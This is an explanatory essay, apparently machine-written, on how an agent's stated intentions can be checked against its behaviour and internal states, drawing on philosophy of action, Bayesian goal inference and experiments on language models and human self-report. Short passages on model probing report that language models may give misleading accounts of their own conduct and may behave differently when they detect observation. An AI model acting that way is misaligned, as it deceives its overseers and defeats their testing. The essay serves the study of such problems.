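# Checking an agent's stated intentions against its behaviour and internal states

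## What an intention is and why an agent's word may not settle it

An intention is a commitment to do something. It guides what the agent does, and it differs from wanting a result or expecting one. People judge each other's conduct partly by the intention behind it, and researchers now ask about the intentions of animals and AI systems too. The usual way to find out what someone intended is to ask. The answer is evidence, but the person may not give one, may lie or may be mistaken.

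Suppose a man carries a ladder away from his neighbour's house while children are playing nearby and the neighbour is on the roof. He may want to keep the children from climbing it, or he may want to strand the neighbour. A film of the event would look the same either way. It would help to know whether he had seen the neighbour, whether the two had quarrelled, and whether he brings the ladder back when the neighbour shouts. His own explanation would also help, if we could rely on it. But any of these clues can mislead. For example, a man who thought only of the children might be too embarrassed to come back.

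### Wanting, predicting, aiming and intending

A person can want sunny weather tomorrow but cannot intend it, because nothing they do can bring it about. Wanting to do something is also different from deciding to do it. Someone who has just been insulted may want to hit back, and may even expect to, knowing his own temper, without having decided to. So wanting to act and believing that one will act are not enough for an intention.

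People often express intentions and predictions in the same words. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam." A student who defends this by pointing to earlier failures is predicting, while one who defends it by saying how much it will annoy his parents is expressing an intention. Evidence that he will fail supports the prediction, whereas the intention rests on whatever makes failing attractive to him. A reader who has only a sentence in the future tense therefore cannot always tell whether it states an intention.

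The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what commitment adds to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes his view that intentions are parts of plans. They control conduct, and people tend not to reconsider them without cause and use them to work out what else to do. A woman who intends to fly to Oslo on Friday has to find a ticket, turns down a dinner invitation for Friday evening, and does not ask herself each morning whether to go. A mere wish to see Oslo would require none of this. Bratman adds two requirements of rationality. Intentions should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and someone who intends an end and believes a step is necessary for it should either intend that step or give up the end. He defends both requirements on the grounds that planning lets people settle matters in advance that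 they could not think through on the spot, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that these requirements exist beyond the ordinary reasons for acting. But even if Bratman is wrong about what rationality demands, he has described signs of an intention beyond what the agent says. An agent who intends to do something tends to look for means, reject options that would get in the way, and persist to some degree. These signs are not proof, because people plan badly and do many things on purpose without planning them.

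Bratman also distinguishes intending a result from aiming at it. It can make sense for a bidder to bid hard in two auctions even if the auctioneer has linked them so that nobody can win both. If bidding to win meant intending to win, she would have two intentions that she knows cannot both succeed, which would be irrational. Bratman concludes that she intends only to try in each auction, and that winning is a goal that guides her bids. Hugh McCann objected that this adds intention-like states unnecessarily. One can instead say that she intends to win both and that the demand for consistency does not always hold. On either reading, behaviour that steers towards an outcome is better evidence of a goal than of a settled commitment.

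John Searle distinguished an intention for the future from the intention in an act already under way. A reviewer may intend to write a review before opening the book, while a woman who sees a friend across the street may wave on purpose without having planned to. An act can therefore be intentional without a prior plan. An agent may also drop a plan within days of announcing it.

An act can match a prior intention, and even be caused by it, without being intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance and disagree about whether anyone can say in general terms how an intention must cause an act for the act to be intentional. So when an agent sincerely states an intention and the stated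 result follows, an investigator cannot tell from that alone how the intention led to the result.

### The man at the pump

Most later work on intention starts from Anscombe's short book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe argued that intentional acts are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply when the agent can truthfully reply that he did not know he was doing that.

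*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints the best-known example from Anscombe's book. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow, undetectable poison because the people who live in the house are party chiefs who run a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner hopes that better men will take power, and has told the man at the pump all of this. As he pumps, the man's arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, his shadow on a rockery happens to look like a face, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

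All of these are true descriptions of what he is doing. He can say why he is pumping, but if asked why he is clicking out that rhythm, he may say that he had not noticed. The same act is therefore intentional as pumping but not as rhythm-making. Anscombe also found an order among the intentional descriptions. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Each later description gives the intention with which he does the earlier things, and the last can serve as the intention of the whole series.

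An honest report can be true and still leave out what the questioner most needs to know. "I was filling the cistern" is correct, but it does not reveal whether the agent had a further purpose in filling it.

Suppose the man says that he knew about the poison but did not care, and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not one of the answers that mark an act as intentional, so he did not poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a man who is paid to pump, and carries on after learning of the poison, does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths. Both views imply that the man has no intention to poison, but they disagree about whether the word "intentionally" covers results that an agent knowingly brings about. Both also distinguish a result that the agent is committed to producing from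 a side effect that the agent merely expects, and that distinction is worth keeping.

The distinction also lets the man at the pump claim the innocent side of it just by saying so. Anscombe saw this difficulty and asked whether people can determine what they intend simply by saying what it is. No private mental event settles the matter either because, as Speaks explains the argument, a person might silently say "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke.

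Anscombe also remarks that someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot calmly accept that the first will not produce the second. This suggests a check: we could tell the man that the household moved out last night. If he stops pumping, the deaths were probably part of his purpose. If he continues, his story about the job becomes more believable, though he may disbelieve the news, or may have wanted both the wages and the deaths.

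### Knowing what one is doing without looking

There is still reason to give an agent's own word some weight, because people ordinarily know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Anscombe compared this with knowing the position of one's limbs, since a person does not work out that a knee is bent from a tingle in it. An agent's knowledge of their own intentional acts likewise does not rest on observation, and Anscombe called it practical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* illustrates it with her example of a man who directs the construction of a building by giving every order himself, without seeing the site or receiving reports from it. If all goes well, he knows what the workers have done, because they did it on his orders.

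Suppose a man goes round a town shopping from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man ends up with margarine in his basket. If the detective wrote "butter", the detective's list is wrong and he should correct it. If "butter" is on the shopper's list, the list is fine and the shopper has bought the wrong thing. Changing the word to "margarine" would not correct his mistake. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's list has to match the basket, while the basket has to match the shopper's list.

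A gap between what an agent said it would do and what it did is therefore not enough to show that the agent lied or was ignorant about itself. It may have meant what it said and then made a mistake in carrying it out, or it may have changed its mind. An account given afterwards is different because it describes something that has already happened. If the shopper gets home and explains why he bought margarine, and his explanation does not fit what happened, the mistake is in the explanation. In this respect he is in much the same position as the detective, apart from whatever access he still has to his reasons.

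Philosophers dispute how good that access is. Donald Davidson imagined a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once. The man may be intentionally making all ten without knowing whether the bottom sheets are taking the ink. Defenders of Anscombe reply that he knows he is engaged in making ten copies, even if he is unsure he will succeed. Paul Grice objected that if deciding to do something were enough to know that one will do it, decision would be a kind of licensed wishful thinking. He held that people know what they intend, and infer what they will do from that and from what they know of their abilities.

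Self-deception is a more serious problem for Anscombe's definition than either objection. Speaks points out that a self-deceived person can act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why, and sees no way for the definition to get around this. The man with the ladder may know without looking that he is moving it, but wrongly believe that he is doing so for the children's sake. Practical knowledge is most secure about what one is doing, while disputes about intention are usually about why.

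### How a report can fail

A report is anything an agent says or writes about its own intentions, reasons or states. An agent's stated reason for an act is the reason it gives, and its operative reason is the consideration that led it to act. Asking an agent for its reason works when the two match. It can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

Sometimes an agent gives no report of its intentions. A rat cannot explain why it pressed a lever, a patient may be unable to speak, and a person who can speak may never have put the matter into words. This silence is not evidence that an intention is absent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discussed below for its claims about AI, notes that speakers can mean a particular person or thing by a word without being able to articulate that intention. Without a report, the check has to rely on conduct,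 particularly under altered conditions. A researcher can change what the act brings about, or how much the agent values the result, and see whether the agent adjusts.

An insincere report is one the agent believes to be false. The agent is hiding a true answer, so the useful evidence is whatever it did not prepare for the questioner, such as messages to other people, steps taken before anyone asked, and behaviour when it thought nobody was watching. It also helps to find a motive to lie. If the ladder man told a friend the day before that he would leave the neighbour up there all night, his talk of the children is much weaker evidence of what he intended.

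Confabulation, which means giving a sincere but false account without access to the true cause, is harder to detect than lying. Promising immunity or using a working lie detector will not help, because the speaker is not lying, and private letters may repeat the same mistake. It helps if the investigator knows the operative reason, or part of it, independently of anything the agent says. Experimenters get that knowledge by varying one factor at random and confirming that it changes what people do. They then see whether people mention it. Psychologists have run many such experiments and still disagree about the results. Outside the laboratory, usually nobody has controlled the cause, so a confident, honest but mistaken explanation can go uncorrected for years.

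### Language models and the disputed word

A language model can produce explanations of its conduct on demand, so all of this applies to it in some form. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how such a system works. The model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units connected by numerical weights, which training adjusts. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It adds a likely one to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inside the network, each token starts as a list of numbers, which each layer revises based on the surrounding tokens. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. Developers train the network first on an enormous body of text, and then on examples of good conversation and human rankings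 of its answers, which turn a text-completer into an assistant.

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because a model computes each new token from the earlier ones, this reasoning can shape the answer. But it is still output, and the computation that produced the answer may have depended on something the text doesn't mention. Researchers can also examine the activations directly by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present; the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe its behaviour, a technique known as steering. In one experiment of this general kind, erasing information about singular and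 plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Whether a model has intentions for any of these methods to find is disputed. Part of the confusion comes from the word "intentionality", which philosophers use for the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something, a much broader notion than intending to act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers an argument that models' words have this aboutness and finds that, even if it succeeds, it leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that models really have the agency people attribute to them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that meaning requires intention, because words are often ambiguous and it takes a specific intention to refer or communicate to settle what they mean. Matthew Mandelkern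 and Tal Linzen, whose position the paper disputes, think that a very lightweight intention to belong to a linguistic community might be enough. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models cannot.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more receptive. They divide the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act, and argue that models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. But representing an intention is different from having one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposed that a model predicting text sometimes infers, roughly and in part, the writer's intentions, and that these inferences then influence the model's output. If so, a probe might detect an intention that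 belongs to a character or an imagined author, and showing that the model itself was committed to anything would take further work.

Some philosophers reject the demand for an inner state. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, attributing an intention depends on how well doing so predicts behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that such work needs to be grounded in behaviour. According to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks in models for particular features of intentions that beliefs lack. These include planning and a directive function, which is roughly the role that the shopper's list plays and the detective's does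 not. A model might have some of these features without the others, and researchers can test for each one before agreeing on what to call the result.

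## What behaviour and internal evidence can establish in principle

When an agent gives no account of its intention, or gives one that we have reason to doubt, we have to infer the intention from what it does, as people routinely do with each other. If a woman in the street stops, turns round and runs the other way, passers-by will guess that she has forgotten something or has seen her bus. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum treat such guesses as the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. The observer starts with the actions and infers which goal would have led a sensible agent to choose them.

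### From acts to goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the goal seemed before the agent did anything. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the posterior, which is how probable each goal is given those actions.

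The likelihood depends on how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assume that every step carries a penalty, and that agents prefer routes to their goals with a low total penalty but sometimes choose badly. They choose badly less often when a parameter, β, is higher. If one move has an expected penalty two units lower than another, the agent is about 55 times as likely to make it when β is 2, but less than three times as likely when β is 0.5. So a detour is strong evidence that the agent is heading somewhere else if β is high, but may be very weak evidence if β is low.

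Suppose the man who carried off his neighbour's ladder does so on several afternoons, while the neighbour is repairing the roof and children are playing below. Each time he lays the ladder in the long grass and goes home. At first we consider two possible goals, keeping the children from climbing the ladder and borrowing it for a job of his own. Borrowing is a common reason for taking a ladder, so we give it a prior of 70% and give keeping the children off it 30%. A man worried about the children might well hide the ladder in the grass, say with probability 0.6. A borrower would seldom leave it there unused, say with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for keeping the children off the ladder and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for borrowing it, which scale to 72% and 28%. A second afternoon like the first raises the probability that he wants to keep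 the children off the ladder to 94%.

But we left out the possibility that he wants to strand the neighbour. A man with that goal would be just as likely to hide the ladder in the grass. Suppose we give this goal a prior of 10% and share the other 90% between the first two in the same proportion as before. If the afternoons are independent of one another, the probabilities develop like this:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood each afternoon | After 1 afternoon | After 2 | After 10 |
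|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the children | 27% | 0.6 | 56.8% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Borrow the ladder | 63% | 0.1 | 22.1% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
| Strand the neighbour | 10% | 0.6 | 21.1% | 25.8% | 27.0% |

Borrowing soon becomes an unlikely explanation. The other two goals keep the ratio of 2.7 to 1 that we gave them at the start, and a thousand more such afternoons would not change it. This is called underdetermination, which means that several attributions of intention fit the same evidence equally well. The figure of 73% is misleading because it seems to come from ten observations, when the preference for the kinder explanation over the crueller one comes entirely from our prior opinion of neighbours.

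To separate the two goals, we need a situation in which they call for different acts. Suppose the neighbour is on the roof while the children are at school. A man who cares only about the children has almost no reason to touch the ladder, so we put the probability that he takes it at 0.03. For a man who wants to strand the neighbour, it stays at 0.6. If the ladder disappears, the probability that he wanted to strand the neighbour rises from 27% to 88%. If it stays, the probability that he was protecting the children rises from 73% to 87%. A man who wanted both things would also take the ladder that day, so its disappearance would show that wanting to strand the neighbour was enough to make him act, but not that he never cared about the children. To test that, we would have to see what he does when the children are playing and nobody is on the roof.

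Baker and colleagues tested a similar contrast in an experiment. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. In some mazes, the shortest path to either of two goals went round a solid wall, and participants rated those two about equally until the dot had passed the wall and turned. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shorter path to one of the two. When the dot went round the wall anyway, participants rated that goal less likely several steps earlier than they did with the solid wall, although the dot had made the same moves in both mazes.

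The model that allowed the dot to change its goal on the way matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82, and one that allowed a stop along the way reached 0.93. A crude rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, because most of the mazes were easy enough for every model to give similar answers. The differences grew when 16 people saw a dot's whole path and judged what it had wanted earlier on. The fixed-goal model fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model reached 0.95.

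These figures describe how people attribute goals, but they cannot show that the attributions were right, because the experimenters drew the paths and the dots had no goals. The experimenters also told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien and marked its possible destinations, which is help that observers often lack.

Some agents know that they are being watched and how their observers reason. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses a model of such reasoning to predict how viewers will experience an animated character. A dishonest person can similarly predict how observers will interpret his acts, and choose ones that suggest a goal he does not have. The innocent and guilty explanations then predict the same acts, and an observer can tell them apart only in a situation the person did not prepare for.

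### When we do not know how the agent chooses

Every step so far assumed that the man usually does what serves his goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into a policy, which determines what the agent does in every situation. All of the agent's good sense, bias and carelessness belong to the planner. They then suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, which is more than anyone could learn by watching, and wants to recover the reward function.

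An agent's policy alone cannot establish its reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. A less artificial case is an agent that does the opposite of what it values. Suppose one person values tea at 5 and coffee at 2 and picks the higher, while another values tea at −5 and coffee at −2 and picks the lower. Both drink tea. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The two agents behave identically in every situation, so even a well-chosen test like the school day cannot tell them apart.

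Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second agent, absurd as it seems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. Reversing both parts takes little more than two minus signs, so the absurd agent is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One gives the agent no preferences and a planner that just outputs what the agent does. Another gives it a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, so that it never makes a mistake. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it has to record which mistakes the person makes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, and their results hold only for programming languages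 that can express operations such as reversal briefly.

An observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it expresses a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. One of the most common is Baker and colleagues' assumption that agents choose well apart from random slips. It makes the inference possible again, but an observer who relies on it will misread anyone whose mistakes follow a pattern. For example, someone who puts off going to the dentist every month for years will seem not to care about their teeth. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same assumption and acknowledges that it covers unsystematic errors but not other kinds of imperfect rationality.

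A richer assumption about how the agent plans can improve goal inference. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) modelled agents with limited capacity to plan, who revise their plans as they go. The method could infer goals even from attempts that failed or doubled back, and it outperformed methods that did not model planning this way. However, it assumes a specific weakness in the agent. If the real weakness is something else, such as a false belief or a bad temper, the method may explain the resulting behaviour by inferring the wrong goal.

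We could also ask the agent which of its acts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own rationality are unstable. In one study they cite, participants who heard an argument for one choice sometimes changed their minds about what had been rational. So an agent's report can supply the missing assumption, but we first have to find out how far to trust the agent about its own mistakes.

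People still often agree about what someone wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. In the ladder case, it is fairly safe to assume that a grown man does not regularly defeat his own purposes. The assumption is riskier for an unfamiliar animal or a new kind of AI system, because we know less about the mistakes it tends to make.

### Would the agent still have acted?

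Even when we know an agent's goals, we may not know which results of a particular act it intended. One test, described in the previous section, is to tell the man who pumps poisoned water that the household has moved out and see whether he stops. Two groups of computer scientists have turned this kind of test into a definition of intention.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) says roughly that an agent intends a result if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that result. To test this, we hold the result fixed as it would be if the agent acted. If some other act would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent was acting to bring about that result.

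Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar test and give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The money is worth more to him than the garage. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire and would keep the garage, so he intends to collect the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still light the fire for the money, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

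The test needs refining for people who act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No single benefit would persuade her to give, but two might. If only one were fixed, the other two could still give her enough reason to donate, and the simple test would imply that she did not intend the fixed one. Both definitions therefore look for the smallest group of results that, once fixed together, would make another act just as good, and they count everything in that group as intended. Alice's donation also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, but the group doesn't need to include that, so she did not intend to receive it.

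Which results an agent intends also depends on what we compare the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead.

Whether the test counts a result as intended also depends on how finely we divide up the results. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate results, the person at the lever intends the collision, which stops the trolley, but not the death. If we treat them as one result, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that the second description suits someone who cannot imagine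 hitting the man without killing him. But then we have to know how she thought about the situation before we can use the test to find out what she intended.

Ward and colleagues found another fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. It treats the best outcome the agent thinks possible as the intended one, even if the agent has no influence over it. They imagine a program that recommends videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the program. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the viewing time it gets from sleeping users and not the viewing time it gets by choosing videos. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this by requiring that, in the agent's view, its choice causes the outcome.

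Both definitions refer to the agent's beliefs and values, which an observer usually does not know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses behaviour alone, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome in the world and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition under two strong assumptions about the agent, that it always makes the best choice however the experimenter changes the situation, and that it changes course only when it gains by doing so.

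Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One program had been trained with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its run. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every group of outcomes, as their definition requires, is not practical even in a game.

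An experiment with GPT-4 shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may have recognised what the text was about only when the added sentence named the explosive in English. Or the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

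In both explanations, the extra sentence changed more than the outcome. This problem is common because an experimenter can seldom fix an outcome without the agent learning something else. The man at the pump, for example, may wonder why someone is telling him that the household has gone. Animal researchers use a related method called outcome devaluation, in which they make the result of an act less attractive to the animal instead of supplying that result without the act.

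These tests show what an agent is acting for, which is only part of what "intention" means. A woman who bids in two linked auctions, knowing that she cannot win both, would stop bidding in either one if someone guaranteed her its prize. She therefore passes the test for both, although Bratman would say that winning each auction is only her goal, not her intention. Establishing commitment requires other evidence, such as whether she rejects plans that depend on losing.

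### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why he did it. Suppose a man visits his sick aunt. He wants to comfort her, and he also wants her to leave him her house. Either desire would be enough to make him visit, but this time he went only because he wanted the house.

The counterfactual definitions cannot capture this. If the house were certain to be his, he would still visit to comfort her, and if someone else were certain to comfort her, he would still visit for the house. Staying at home becomes as good as going only when both results are certain. The smallest group therefore contains both results, and the definitions imply that he intended both. They use the value he places on each result, which is the same whichever thought moved him.

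Davidson held that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act, but a reason can also cause an act in the wrong way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The idea upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that by then he had no other option, so he did not let go intentionally. That seems right, but to conclude it we must already know that he had lost control, and a film of his hands might not show that.

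Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes one account of the nephew true. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on language models, quotes Dennett's remark that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure". Dennett judges such attributions by their predictions, so on his view there would be no real difference between the two accounts of the nephew if they predicted exactly the same behaviour in all circumstances. In practice their predictions probably differ, since a man thinking about a house may ask about the roof and look up when the solicitor rings. Someone who takes Dennett's view can therefore keep looking for finer differences in behaviour.

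On Dennett's view, we can rule out the person who always does the opposite of what he values, because we start by assuming that the agent is broadly rational. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and we make it openly. But we may not learn much about a particular system this way. One reader commenting on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that we can say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm without expecting it to make long-term plans. Someone who says that a language model wants something still has to specify which predictions follow. Another reader objects that Dennett criticised behaviourism and expected explanations of goals to mention internal states, so his view may be less purely behavioural than it appears.

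On a representational view, an intention is an internal state that is about some outcome and helps cause the behaviour. If so, there is a fact about what moved the nephew even if nobody could discover it from his conduct. This view fits Davidson's problem better, as well as the way we ordinarily ask which of two motives someone acted on. But identifying an intention is then hard, because it requires finding the state, working out what it is about and showing that it caused the act.

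### What looking inside adds

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this access makes up for the limited behavioural evidence about these models. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying a model's mental states. Researchers usually list the features that a belief, a desire or an intention should have, then look for a state inside the network that has them. But quite different mental states can share most of those features.

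Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. This acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with her other statements, much as a belief would. We can tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while an acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on sentences labelled true and false could make such a fine distinction.

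Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for intentions. Iwan Williams examined research on how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The model can settle on "hat" as the last word while "cat", which would also rhyme, continues to influence how it writes the line. Williams thinks this does not look like commitment, since committing to one option should rule out the others. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out one plan while keeping a second one available. They argue that the same internal finding fits a system with or without commitments, and that we need to see how the system behaves elsewhere to decide which it is.

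A case from neuroscience illustrates how behaviour can guide the search for internal mechanisms. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied the fish's brains by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish communicating, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

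Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe models across many kinds of conversation and to use severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The day when the children are at school is a fairly severe test of whether the man wants to strand his neighbour, because a man who cared only about the children would take the ladder just 3% of the time. But Friedman and Duede also concede that models often give misleading accounts of what they do and may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. If a model behaves well only under observation, varied tests won't reveal this when the model recognises them as tests, just as more afternoons with the children in the garden wouldn't reveal what the man wants.

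The best reply to them starts from that concession, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet either can lead her to call. Suppose that Alice runs on a computer program. If she wants the money, the program works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, the program judges her chance of winning from his manner and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read the program would know which goal she had, even though she calls in both cases.

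As Armstrong and Mindermann say, this works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the quantities in a neural network. We can check by changing the cards while Bob's manner stays the same and seeing whether the number changes. We can then overwrite the number and see whether she folds. These checks use behaviour, as Friedman and Duede recommend, but we use them to establish what an internal state does. The same approach could help distinguish belief from acceptance, since researchers can change the stakes and observe a model's activations as well as its answers.

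Friedman and Duede are right that an internal state does not show by itself what it means. Their case for relying mainly on behaviour is weaker when a system may be acting for an audience, because a state whose meaning has been well tested can then distinguish between explanations that all fit the visible behaviour. Establishing what a state means is hard for the reason Friedman and Duede give. To train a deception detector, for example, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model intended, and they have few of them.

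## Experiments on people's reports of their own reasons

Experimenters can test people's reports of their own reasons by supplying one of the causes of their behaviour. If that cause changes what people do and hardly anyone mentions it, the reports have left out a real influence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described many such experiments, some of them their own, and concluded that we may have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements and choices. Psychologists and philosophers have debated that conclusion ever since. Researchers now use the same design on language models.

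### Stockings, cords and detergent

In the most famous of these experiments, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey showed 52 shoppers four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually every shopper said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence shoppers with smells. They tentatively suggest that people may look along the row and put off choosing until they have seen most of it.

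In an older experiment, published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people soon found a solution, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and Maier then asked for a different one. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked about the room. People then typically found the swinging solution within 45 seconds.

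When Maier asked people how they had thought of the solution, they said that it had just dawned on them, or that nothing else was left to try. A professor of psychology described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Even their reports are doubtful. Maier had first shown some people another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had already found didn't help. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

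In a third experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a seemingly separate task, in which they named, for example, a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide". On average, eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

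Those explanations may often have been true. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the cue and 20% say it with the cue, about half of the cued students who said it would have said it anyway. A student who mentions her mother's laundry could belong to that half. Even if she does not, the cue may have worked only because she already knew her mother's brand. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the details they varied were often necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that people may have been right to think something else mattered more. So the experiment shows an influence that the group failed to report, but it does not identify any student whose explanation was false.

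People also said they had been influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a film. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. People seem to have reported whatever influences they found plausible. Embarrassment about being swayed by something trivial cannot explain these mistakes.

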